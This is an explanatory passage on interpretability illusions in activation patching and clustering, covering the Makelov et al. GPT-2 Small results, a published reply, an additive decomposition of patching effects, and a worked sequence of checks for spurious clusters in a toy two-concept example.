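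Projecting out a direction can produce the same illusion. Removing (1, 1, 0) from (x, 0, x) leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output is zero for every input. Someone who judged the direction by how much its removal changed the output would conclude that it transmitted everything.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. They used distributed alignment search, which trains directions to change the model's answer when patched. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

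| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that the block's output weights remove or, in the residual stream, the part that doesn't affect the attention heads most important for this task. In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depended on this part. Training even found a direction with a stronger effect after the researchers replaced the block's weights with random ones. They recommend searching in the residual stream and also checking directions in other ways.

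Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The disagreement depends partly on which units one considers basic. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the toy network's hidden space makes the supposedly illusory direction look like the real one, but they reply that attention heads and feed-forward blocks in real models do different jobs, so one shouldn't mix them freely.

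Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a comparison that doesn't require settling this dispute. They use the effect of patching the whole activation as the reference, because measuring it involves no training. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up, at least approximately, to the effect of the whole. In the toy network, patching (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 4, patching the third value also raises it by 4, and patching (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 4. The total is 4, the same as for patching everything. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

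On one benchmark, directions trained to change the output had a median effect two to three times that of patching the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of patching the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared. An unusually large effect is therefore not strong evidence that a direction represents a concept.

Concepts found by clustering a remainder are less prone to this problem. A principal component, or the difference between two cluster means, gives no weight to a coordinate that never varies, so in the toy network neither could include the dormant value. Huang and Hahn defend their blocks similarly, because they chose them to share as little information as possible, whereas an illusory direction shares a lot with the directions perpendicular to it. In the toy network, for example, the readings along (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) are identical.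 Huang and Hahn also patched the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend.

### The checks in order

The checks that need neither labels nor access to the model's later layers are a sensible place to start. The two-concept example with a correlation of 0.8 shows what each check would find. Removing PC1 in that example leaves most points near zero and a small group of exceptions far out on each side. K-means with two clusters then isolates one of these groups instead of splitting the points by the weaker concept t.

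1. **Compare with null data.** Two clusters leave 51% of the variance, compared with 36% for a bell curve, so they fail. Three clusters pass, because each small group gets its own cluster and only 7% of the variance is left, compared with 19% for a bell curve.
2. **Repeat with new samples and seeds.** With two clusters, k-means isolates sometimes one small group and sometimes the other. These two results agree on 90% of the points, but their adjusted Rand index is −0.05. With three clusters, the result is the same every time.
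3. **Remove a random direction instead.** If the activations have many dimensions, this hardly changes them, and k-means with two clusters still splits them by the strong concept s. So the small groups stand out because PC1 is gone, but this doesn't show what they mean.
4. **Vary how much is removed.** Suppose we shrink the PC1 component to a fraction of its length. With two clusters, k-means splits the points by s if the fraction is above 0.19, by t if it is between 0.10 and 0.19, and isolates a small group if it is below 0.10. The three-cluster result also changes, at about 0.11.
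5. **Compare with held-out labels for t.** The match with t falls from 90% of the points before the removal to 55% after it, and using three clusters doesn't help.
6. **Intervene in the model.** Suppose the model reads t along its true direction, w. Patching the remaining direction, PC2, between two activations that differ only in t has 93% of the effect of patching everything.

Labels expose the false cluster most clearly. Intervening on PC2 doesn't expose it, because PC2 is close to w and has a large effect on the answer even though the cluster is false. The intervention tests the direction, but the mistake is in how k-means grouped the points along it.

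Without labels, the fourth check gives the clearest warning, since the three-cluster result passes the first two, but it doesn't show which of the competing groupings is right. To find out, one can compare each small group with the rest of its old cluster in the original activations. The group at (−3, 1) differs by (0, 2) from the other points with s = −1, which lie at (−3, −1), and the group at (3, −1) differs by (0, −2) from the other points with s = 1.

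These differences lie along the same line but point in opposite directions. A concept specific to the exceptions, such as being unusual, would have shifted both groups the same way. The opposite signs instead suggest a single concept that usually agrees with s, and projecting the original activations onto this line recovers t for every point. The comparison works here because the first clustering matched s exactly. In real activations, the comparison would also need enough exceptions to estimate both differences reliably.
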